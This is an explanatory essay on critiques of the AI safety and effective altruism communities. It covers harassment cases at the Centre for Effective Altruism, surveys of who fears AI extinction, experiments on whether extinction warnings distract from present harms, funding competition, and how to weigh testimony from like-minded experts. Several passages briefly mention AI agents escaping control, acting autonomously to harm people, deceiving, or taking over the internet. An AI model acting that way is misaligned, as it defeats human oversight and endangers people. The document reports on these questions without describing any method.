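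The arithmetic is correct but misapplied. It estimates how likely a large house is to contain an offender and leaves out that two women had accused this particular man. Reasoning like this can make a specific accusation seem unremarkable just when people most need to investigate it.

Julia Wise handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for growing the movement. Over seven years she had received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much more serious behavior. She acknowledged that harassment had occurred but questioned whether the movement was to blame, because sexual misconduct happens throughout society and some of the accused had little to do with effective altruism.

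That number can't show whether effective altruism is worse than other communities, because nobody knows how many people belong to it or how many incidents go unreported. Mainstream AI has had similar problems. Gebru has said that a group of white men harassed her at a Google party during an AI conference in Montreal, and that such behavior was "rampant" at those conferences.

Some effective altruists reacted badly to women who complained. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022 that the culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the money and opportunities. She took the post down after one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment."

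### What the inquiries found

One of the men TIME described without naming was on the board of Effective Ventures UK, one of two linked charities that then ran CEA. He resigned in February 2023, and the charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In early 2024 the charities' boards reported that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, that this had upset several of them, and that in at least one case he had kept trying to make contact after being told to stop. He said the last finding confused him, but he accepted that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression and called his actions "wrong and harmful." The boards banned him from their activities for two years.

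The boards also found that CEA's community health team, which handles complaints, had made "important mistakes." Wise was a friend of the man, and the team had no formal procedure for passing such a case to someone else. She had told him his behavior was inappropriate, but she did not alert the full boards until the magazine published its article. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, and did not think anyone's mistakes were intentional. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports these conclusions. The inquiry covered only one man, and it neither confirms nor refutes what the other women said.

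CEA mishandled another case soon afterward. Frances Lorenz, who organized its conferences, described it in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026). In November 2024 a colleague sent managers a document that described her rape, which had happened outside work, and speculated about her mental health. At least 11 of the roughly 50 people at CEA eventually had access to it, including the chief executive. They took no action to protect her for about nine months, and Lorenz knew about the document only because one of them told her privately.

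After she complained, an outside lawyer found that the document was harassment. CEA issued a no-contact order, although she and her colleague worked in the same office, and staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

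CEA's chief executive apologized publicly. He said the document was mainly a complaint about a colleague's behavior, and that managers had focused on this and failed to recognize the rest as harassment. The man who wrote it has left. CEA also hired a more experienced personnel manager and reached a settlement with Lorenz that did not require her to keep silent.

This is stronger evidence than most of the allegations from 2023, because two outside reviews support Lorenz's central complaint. Her explanation is more debatable. She blames misogyny and a habit among effective altruists of asking whether a man meant any harm. She argues that people who do harm are rarely reliable about their own intentions, so a community that presumes good faith will hardly ever find abuse. Inexperienced managers could have made many of the same mistakes without sharing that habit. But CEA had already rewritten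 its harassment policy after an earlier case, which supports her view that new rules alone would not solve the problem.

### How satisfied are members?

The 2024 EA Survey found fairly high satisfaction among effective altruists, with a modest difference by gender. The averages below come from that survey.

| | Men | Everyone else | White | Not white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the community (1–10) | 7.24 | 6.88 | 7.13 | 7.22 |
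| Likelihood of still being involved in three years (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.41 | 5.53 | 5.54 |
| Effect on mental health (1–5, where 3 is no change) | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.26 | 3.41 |

The gender gap in satisfaction is too large to be sampling error, but it is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlap heavily. The gap was almost the same in the previous survey. Satisfaction did not differ significantly by race, and non-white respondents reported slightly better effects on their mental health than white respondents did. These results are inconsistent with a community that makes most of its women or people of color miserable.

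The surveys are weak evidence about harassment, however, because people who leave a movement seldom answer them. Suppose 100 women join, and 20 leave after bad experiences and would rate the community 2 out of 10, while the 80 who stay would rate it 7. A survey of the 80 would give an average of 7, but the average for all 100 would be 6.

Even among people who stay, an average can hide rare but serious harm. If 3 percent of women had an experience that lowered their rating by five points, the average for all women would fall by only 0.15. The racial comparison combines everyone who is not white, so Asian respondents' answers could also mask a different experience among Black members.

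### Attempts to widen the field

CEA's community health team changed its procedures after the 2023 case. Caseworkers now consult one another on difficult complaints, can more easily hand over cases that involve a friend, and check monthly whether they are following the new practices. But *CEA's response to sexual harassment* reports that when Lorenz told the team about the document, CEA said the team should not get involved in a personnel matter. The new procedures were little help because another department controlled the case.

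Other efforts try to bring in new people. Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 as a program for women and non-binary people interested in effective altruism. Women's share of applicants to MATS has risen, though nobody has shown that any particular program caused the increase. Partly blinded review at MATS made no visible difference to results by gender.

At the Black in AI Safety & Ethics fellowship, Silva did most of the work on the count of how often safety papers mention race. This suggests that recruiting different people can lead to different research, though one project isn't enough to tell how often that happens or whether fellows go on to jobs in the field.

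Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, co-founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for people who make videos about AI safety. He told Transformer that "if brown people don't have a voice," no solution will benefit him. In March 2026 one of the fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organized a protest outside Anthropic's office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. This was only one event, and the fellowship's larger audience is online, but a new way of reaching the public did not immediately draw a different crowd.

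Singh also says that people in AI safety rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Diversity programs would struggle especially to meet that standard, because nobody can show that a broader movement would be more effective until someone has built one.

Lorenz (2026) announced in October, in *Discrimination in AI safety*, that she and two colleagues are collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination in AI safety and the wider effective altruist world. They plan to ask funders such as Coefficient Giving to require minimum standards from the organizations they support. Because they are asking for bad experiences, the reports won't show how common harassment is. But they could show where complaints procedures fail, and funders can put more pressure on an organization than an unhappy employee can.

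### A small world

Transformer offers an explanation for the field's slowness to open up that doesn't depend on anyone's prejudice. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger, who is "literally a random person from the internet" he has to vet. People who think superintelligence may be only a few years away have even less patience for vetting strangers. If most of the people they know are white men, they will keep hiring white men without meaning to.

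Funding and friendships reinforce this. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and many of the field's training programs depend on a small circle of donors. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from within the field. Researchers, funders and company staff in the Bay Area are often one another's friends, housemates or partners. The essay warns that people in such a group can mistake agreement for truth. It gives as a possible example the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which Dan Hendrycks has called "misguided" and attributed to the views of Anthropic's leaders and their allies among grantmakers.

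The community's small size also makes harassment harder to report. Many of the women who spoke to TIME asked for anonymity because so few people controlled the jobs they wanted. A researcher who accuses an influential man may be accusing her landlord's friend or her next funder's partner. More employers and funders from outside the community would give her other ways to find work and funding.

The 2026 essay in Transformer argued that AI safety also needs outsiders for political reasons. It said the people AI is already hurting, such as recent graduates who cannot find work and women targeted by deepfakes, are among the least represented in the field. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said they belong at the center of a movement because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest."

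Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a popular movement could damage both and end up dropping extinction from its demands. This is a serious objection to building a mass movement, but not to hiring strangers or investigating complaints properly, since a field can do both and remain small and expert.

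## Is fear of AI catastrophe confined to white men, and does it crowd out other harms?

Much of the critique depends on two claims, that fear of an AI catastrophe belongs mainly to privileged white men and that talking about catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Polls of the American public contradict the first claim. Experiments have not found that extinction headlines distract readers from those harms, but the critics worry more about the effect on funding, laws and official agendas, where the evidence is thinner and more mixed.

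### Who fears extinction?

Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." Forty-five percent were very or somewhat concerned. The last column below comes from a separate question about whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

| | Respondents | Very concerned about extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | Expect negative effects on society |
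|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 533 | 16% | 45% | 40% |
| Women | 565 | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| White | 722 | 14% | 43% | 48% |
| Black | 141 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27% | 47% | 39% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22% | 49% | 47% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 254 | 15% | 43% | 37% |

Men and women were almost equally likely to be concerned about extinction. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to be very concerned. The sample included so few Black and Hispanic people that the margin of error on each of those gaps is almost 10 points, which the 11-point gap between Black and white respondents only just exceeds. The income gap could easily be due to chance. Still, these figures provide no evidence that concern about extinction is confined to white or well-off people.

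YouGov's tables don't break down results by race and gender together, so there is no figure for white men. But white men could hardly be far more worried than everyone else. Suppose 60 percent of them were concerned. For the white average to be 43 percent, only about 26 percent of white women could be concerned. For the average among women to be 46 percent, about 85 percent of all other women would then have to be concerned. That is very unlikely, since fewer than half of Black and Hispanic respondents were. The tables also have no column for Asian Americans, which is a serious gap because many AI researchers are Asian.

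The fear was already common in 2023, when YouGov put the same question to 20,810 adults and found 46 percent concerned. A second poll with different wording and question order gave nearly the same result. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

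Poll results depend heavily on wording and timing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." People can more easily agree that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race, and Quinnipiac asked after a summer of reports about AI agents escaping control. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which need not mean killing everyone.

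The worry these polls measure is widespread but not strong. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of the whole sample named AI as one of their top two issues. Critics could therefore accept that women and people of color share the fear and still say that a much narrower group decided to build careers and institutions around it.

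### General unease about AI

General unease about AI is not a good measure of fear of extinction, as the table's last column shows. White respondents were much more likely than Black respondents to expect AI to harm society, but less likely to be very concerned that it would end the human race. Women were more pessimistic than men about AI's overall effects, but the two groups differed little on extinction.

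Other surveys find the same gender gap in general attitudes. In late 2023, researchers asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada to rate, from 1 to 10, whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to ScienceBlog. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* attributes part of the gap to differences in how people feel about risk in general and how exposed they are to AI. In one test, women chose guaranteed money over a gamble that might have paid more, and did so more often than men.

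*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which reviews earlier research on American attitudes, calls race an inconsistent predictor of how people respond to AI.

Nor do women reliably worry about bias while men worry about losing control. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 50.5 percent of the 1,400 people who named loss of human agency as a risk of AI, and 45.8 percent of the 676 who named bias. (Loss of agency can mean nothing worse than relying too much on a machine.)

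### What about AI researchers?

AI researchers' opinions matter most to the critique, but no survey of them appears to break down fear of extinction by gender or race. The closest is a Pew Research Center survey that asked AI experts whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Eighty-one percent of the men and 64 percent of the women expected to benefit. This result cannot show whether female experts fear extinction more than male ones, because someone can expect AI to hurt her career without expecting it to kill anyone.

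Knowledge of AI safety may also affect how worried researchers are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may persuade people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

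### The white male effect

Given research on other hazards, it seems odd that white men should lead a movement of alarm. In the early 1990s, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz compared answers to a US survey about environmental health by race and gender. White men rated a wide range of dangers, from nuclear waste to street drugs, lower than everyone else did, according to Science News' *Risky Business*. Researchers call this the "white male effect."

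The name is slightly misleading because most white men are not unusually fearless. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000), summarizing earlier work, attributes the gap mainly to about 30 percent of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. A minority of that size can easily pull down an average. If 70 percent of white men rated a hazard 3 out of 4, like everyone else, and the other 30 percent rated it 1.5, white men would average 2.55. In a newer national survey that Finucane and colleagues analyzed, white men again stood apart, but the differences were "more complex than originally thought."

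One proposed explanation is that women and Black Americans feel more vulnerable because they have less political power and less trust in the authorities. That explains part of the gap, but race and gender still predicted how people rated risks when Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) took such attitudes into account. Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed in *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition* that people dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten the activities that give their group its status. The unusually fearless white men tended to hold individualistic and anti-egalitarian views. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012) points out, however, that high taxes on business alarm these men more than other people.

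The effect describes averages across the population, while safety researchers are a small group who chose their field largely because they were worried. Even if all of them were white men, they could all have come from the 70 percent of white men who are not unusually fearless. Their fear of AI therefore doesn't show that everyone else should be terrified.

Critics can make better use of the effect, because it fits the standpoint argument's claim that comfortable people notice fewer dangers. But it does not explain why the same men would overrate the risk of extinction. Effective altruists also lean heavily to the left, so they do not much resemble the anti-egalitarian men in these studies.

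Kahan's explanation could be stretched to fit the Computer History Museum's account of intelligent men who feel threatened by a more intelligent machine. It could just as well predict that these men would dismiss AI's dangers, because AI has brought many of them money and prestige. Since the explanation fits both alarm and calm, it does little to explain why a particular person is alarmed.

According to Science News, the white men in this research who rated risks lowest trusted experts more than other people did and resisted giving the public a say in government decisions about risk. This finding resembles the critics' complaint about consent, but nobody appears to have tested whether AI safety researchers share that attitude.

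### Women, people of color and non-Western institutions

Many well-known people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously are not white men. Ajeya Cotra wrote some of the field's most influential forecasts of when AI might transform the world. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers about the technology's risks. Dawn Song of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, joined Bengio and Hinton in warning of extreme risks from AI in a *Science* paper.

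Organizations outside the West also work on catastrophic AI risk, including Concordia AI in Beijing and the ILINA Program in Nairobi. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the governments of China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among those that signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

These examples disprove the claim that only white men worry about AI catastrophe, but they cannot show who typically does. If 90 percent of a field of 1,000 people were white men, the other 100 would still make a long list of names. Governments also sign declarations for diplomatic reasons, and "catastrophic" includes harms much less severe than extinction.

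Skepticism about AI catastrophe is not confined to one group either. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis disputes two of that year's best-known warnings, "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on the same long-standing chain of reasoning, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals.

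### Do extinction headlines distract readers?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether such warnings distract people. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

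Hoes and Gilardi randomly chose which news headlines each participant saw. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some described harms it was already causing, such as spreading bias, and others described its benefits. Participants then reported how concerned they were about different risks. If headlines about catastrophe crowd out other worries, people who read them should have reported less concern about present harms than people who did not.

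The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that each new fear pushes out an old one, but it doesn't rule out slower effects. Reading a few headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments measured what people said immediately afterward, not how they voted or what they did. Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

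*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true." It does make one fair point about the researchers' motives. Hoes had called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom," so any bias she had was probably against the people her result helped.

Later polls fit the experiments. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, after three years of prominent extinction warnings, 81 percent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes and 65 percent about AI reinforcing society's biases, compared with 45 percent about extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting autonomously.

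Extinction may be a poor subject for getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect the threat to their own lives. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a professional interest in which messages work, though that interest does not obviously favor this conclusion.

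### What opinion experiments leave out

Critics can accept all of this and still say that the experiments tested the wrong thing. A person can be extremely concerned about both bias and extinction, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give $10 million to each, and a government can put only so many subjects on a summit agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, makes this distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented social and environmental harms less visible.

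*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this institutional version of the claim into two steps, each of which needs evidence. First, talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment. Second, that would have to take attention away from present harms. Investment did surge while extinction was in the news, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harms, because companies worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

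A more specific charge is that executives use distant dangers to avoid rules about present ones. According to the same analysis, executives who fight regulation while promoting self-regulation could indeed distract from current harms. But it describes OpenAI's agreements with its staff as restricting discussion of all harms, which would be surprising if the company were trying to draw attention to extinction in particular.

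### Competition for money

AI safety is well funded for a young field. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy alone gave $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI between about 2016 and 2023, or roughly $40 million a year. The money paid for courses, fellowships, conferences and new organizations, so its influence went well beyond individual research projects.

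Nobody appears to have published a comparable total for AI ethics, which would have to include university salaries and many small grants. But funders made some large commitments after extinction entered the news. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, a coalition with many of the same members promised $500 million over five years. These figures cover subjects as varied as education and the arts, and some of the money might have gone to similar work anyway, but they show that present concerns continued to attract funding.

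To show that AI safety took money from AI ethics, critics would also need to know where the money would otherwise have gone. Campos and Schiff use the example of a researcher called Alice. The effect of funding her is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it, when the money might have gone to Bob. Open Philanthropy's other main causes included global health and farm animal welfare. If it had not funded work on AI risk, it would more likely have spent the money on malaria nets than on audits of hiring software. Manheim's complaint that longtermism drew money away from the global poor is therefore more plausible than the claim that it drew money away from AI ethics.

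The argument is weaker for donors who were already interested in technology. Without the influence of effective altruism, a technology billionaire who wanted to do something about AI might well have supported work on bias or labor. Nobody has measured how many such donors there are.

Commercial pressure has weakened both AI ethics and AI safety work inside companies. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. In 2024 OpenAI broke up the team it had created to keep superintelligent AI under control. Both kinds of team can slow a product down without earning anything, which makes them likely targets for cuts when a company is in a hurry.

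The pattern at conferences is similar. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count, but both fields gained a larger share of all papers, while the share on other topics fell. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety.

### Competition for laws and official attention

AI ethics has been more successful in government than its supporters sometimes suggest. Campos and Schiff write that the movement had "unusual success" for such a new area of technology policy, and that government documents on AI very commonly contain long sections on ethics. Such sections are much weaker than enforceable laws, so they are better evidence that governments have paid attention to AI ethics than that people are protected from harm.

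The evidence from legislation is mixed on whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other harms. California is a useful case because it has considered many bills on both. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against sexual deepfakes and laws protecting performers from unauthorized digital copies. The same month he vetoed SB 1047, the country's best-known AI safety bill, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In 2025 he signed a milder safety law, SB 53, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones.

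These examples suggest that legislators can deal with more than one kind of danger. But they are a small selection, and almost nobody defends most of the present-day harms in them. Laws that restrict police use of face recognition or give warehouse workers more power have many more opponents than a law against sexual deepfakes, and critics could reasonably say that these contested laws are the ones they have been asking for. Still, the opponents are usually police forces and employers, who would oppose such laws whether or not anyone feared extinction.

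The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from Britain. The Bletchley Park summit lasted two days and had only about 100 guests, so the government had to choose whom to invite and what to discuss, and it concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and civil-liberties groups, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalized the workers and communities AI affects most.

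In a second, more explicit British example, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Officials described the change as a choice between priorities, as critics had predicted. But fear of extinction may not have been the reason. The government stressed national security in its announcement, which came days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

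In the United States, a change of government hurt both AI safety and AI ethics. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions for scientists working with the government's AI Safety Institute had dropped references to "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness," and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias." If the two fields mainly competed, one would expect the loss of one to help the other.

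Researchers could gather better evidence than these cases provide on whether different harms compete for official attention. They could count the time legislative hearings gave to each kind of harm before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, then compare countries where the statement received heavy coverage with countries where it received little. If attention to discrimination fell most where coverage was heaviest, that would be far stronger evidence for the critics than a list of summits. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether officials neglected present harms because they were thinking about extinction or because they wanted their countries to win the AI race.

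## Is it fair to judge a warning by who gives it?

Most of the critique concerns the race, money, vanity and intellectual ancestors of the people who warn about AI. None of these settles whether AI could kill everyone. Rejecting the warning as false on these grounds would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. It could also be an ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker instead of answering what the speaker said.

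The chemist August Kekulé said the idea that benzene's molecule is a ring came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but he was right about the ring. In the late 1920s, Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring is flat.

### Which versions of the critique commit the fallacy?

Learning where a claim came from can still remove a reason to believe it. Someone who learns that a clock stopped yesterday should check another one, even though the stopped clock may happen to show the right time. Similarly, if people feared AI only because the fear made them feel important, their fear would not be evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

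Whether a critic commits the fallacy therefore depends on the conclusion the critic draws.

| Fact or allegation about the people warning | What does not follow | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| They enjoy feeling important | AI will not cause extinction | Their confidence alone should persuade nobody |
| Some founders held ideas in common with eugenicists | The danger is imaginary | Someone should check for inherited assumptions |
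| Most of them are men, and many are white | The harm they fear is unreal | They may have missed other harms |
| Some of them run AI companies | The warning is a sales pitch | They should not write their own rules |

Several critics draw a conclusion from the middle column, or come close to it. Rudra attributed men's fear of AI to their wish to play superhero, and the Computer History Museum's account attributed it to wounded pride. Neither explanation bears on what a very capable machine would do. Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed, but that would not make it false. Gebru's Wired essay dismisses the apocalypse as something privileged people imagined, without separately arguing that it could not happen.

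Other critics avoid the mistake of judging a warning by who gives it. Greenwood's satire is about who should regulate drones, and Silva and Oduro's count is about what safety researchers leave out. Both criticisms could be right even if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks.

### Taking someone's word

Outsiders cannot test an AI model that a company has not released, so they have to decide whom to believe about it. Facts about the speaker are relevant to that decision, above all what the person could see and what they stand to gain by speaking.

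Marcus sorted Jacob Coxon's claims in this way in September 2026. He first rejected some attacks on Coxon's character, including a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence and a description of him as an entry-level employee. Marcus then said that after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could presumably testify to what many people there think. But Coxon had also told the television host Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and his job gave him no such authority on that question. Marcus complained that journalists rarely separate the two kinds of claim.

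Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is also a judgment. He knows far more than most people about how Anthropic's models behave, but there are no known cases of a civilization building superintelligence from which he could calculate how often extinction follows.

Company leaders are harder to assess because their warnings can both hurt and help their businesses. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that September that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Such a warning could bring costly regulation, but it could also convince investors that the product is powerful. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

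In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that the 2023 pause letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI," the Future of Life Institute. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk also incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in the month the letter came out. These are good reasons not to take Musk's word that his rivals should stop work for six months, but much weaker reasons to distrust Yoshua Bengio, who signed the same letter and had no comparable stake.

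### A hundred people who think alike

Agreement among experts is also a kind of testimony. If 100 researchers separately concluded that AI might kill everyone, outsiders should take notice. Outsiders should be less impressed if the researchers had read the same books, worked with one another and entered the field because they already found the argument convincing.

Statistics offers a way to estimate how much less. Suppose *n* equally accurate people each estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. Write *v* for the variance of one person's error, a measure of how far off that person tends to be. The variance of the group's average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent people it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal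 gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so the group is worth *m* independent judges. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about three.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

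Adding more people of the same kind soon stops helping, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.3, even a million researchers would count as fewer than four. Ten people whose errors correlate at only 0.05 count for twice as much as the original hundred.

Averaging estimates improves accuracy much less when people's errors are correlated. If each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 100 independent estimates would typically be off by two points. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, it would be off by about 11.

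The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety researchers, and nobody can measure it for predictions of extinction, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. Researchers could estimate it roughly from forecasts whose outcomes are already known, such as predictions of when AI would pass a particular test.

The formula is also about shared errors, which are different from shared opinions. Doctors went to similar medical schools, but they agree that smoking causes cancer mainly because the evidence is good. A high correlation also doesn't show which way a group is wrong, so like-minded researchers could all be underestimating the danger.

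Race and gender matter here only to the extent that they lead people to make the same mistakes. Shared reading, employers and friends could easily matter more. The errors of a racially mixed group recruited from a single web forum might be more correlated than those of a group of white men who had never met. Critics in AI ethics also attend the same few conferences and cite one another, so they should give less weight to their own agreement too.

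For AI safety, the remedy is to give more weight to people outside the original circle. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener expressed similar fears long before that circle existed. Most researchers in the survey that Alexander cites had no company ties, so they are probably less likely to make the same mistakes as LessWrong's readers, though both groups follow much of the same news.

### Blind spots and shared decisions

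A speaker's background can also suggest where to look for problems. Buolamwini tested face-analysis software because of her own experience with it, but the evidence that the programs were faulty was the error rates she and Gebru measured. The same standard applies to a safety researcher who looks for deceptive AI because he is frightened of it. If he finds some, his fear is no reason to ignore the result, even though it was not evidence that he would.

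Decisions about what society should do are different, because who makes them can be reason enough to object. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, even if she would rule correctly, and nobody considers it an ad hominem attack to say so.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues made this kind of objection to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with the letter's signers that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, but added that academics should not either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering what AI systems produce.

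A court can replace a judge who has a stake in a case with one who doesn't, but everyone has a stake in human survival. The best available remedy is usually to include more people rather than exclude those already involved. A vote can settle how much risk people are willing to accept, but it can't determine how large the risk is.

### What defenders said about the Wired essay

Soon after Gebru's essay appeared, someone reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement in major news outlets. The post ended with a score of −5 and drew only three comments, so it is a poor guide to what effective altruists in general thought.

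One commenter opposed the database as a waste of time, but also dismissed such articles as "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces." The original poster answered that journalists misrepresent effective altruism because nothing stops them, like a bully who picks on the smallest children. Both remarks are about motives, and neither person identified a false sentence in the essay.

Another commenter engaged with Gebru's argument and thought she had made a good case in "Stochastic Parrots" that existing AI harms marginalized people. But he thought she was wrong to infer that investors had captured AI safety research because some of the same people funded both the research and the companies. This is the complaint about unfair generalization, and it has some force, since funding a researcher does not prove control over the researcher's conclusions. The commenter also said that the best way to prove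 her wrong would be to work on the harms she described, and that he would not miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use.

Since the thread contains no list of errors, the table checks the factual statements in the essay that are most open to dispute.

| Gebru's statement | What the evidence shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism is an "overwhelmingly white male group" | White men were probably about half of survey respondents in 2022, and at most two-thirds | Overstated |
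| Musk and Thiel put significant money into preventing an AI apocalypse | Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million | Supported |
| OpenAI's founders committed $1 billion | They pledged it, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors | True of the pledge |
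| Anthropic raised $704 million "just last year," mostly from billionaires tied to effective altruism | The total is right, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies alone supplied about $500 million. Anthropic announced $580 million of it in 2022, not 2021 | Right about the money, partly wrong about the date |
| "Stochastic Parrots" led Google to fire her and Mitchell | Google says Gebru resigned. It did fire Mitchell, but said she had broken its rules by moving files out of the company | Disputed |

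Wired published details that support Gebru's view that the paper was central to the dispute, though they don't settle whether she resigned. On Thanksgiving Day in 2020, her manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws. He had been told not to send her the list. One complaint was that the paper painted too bleak a picture of the technology. She spent the holiday writing a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper.

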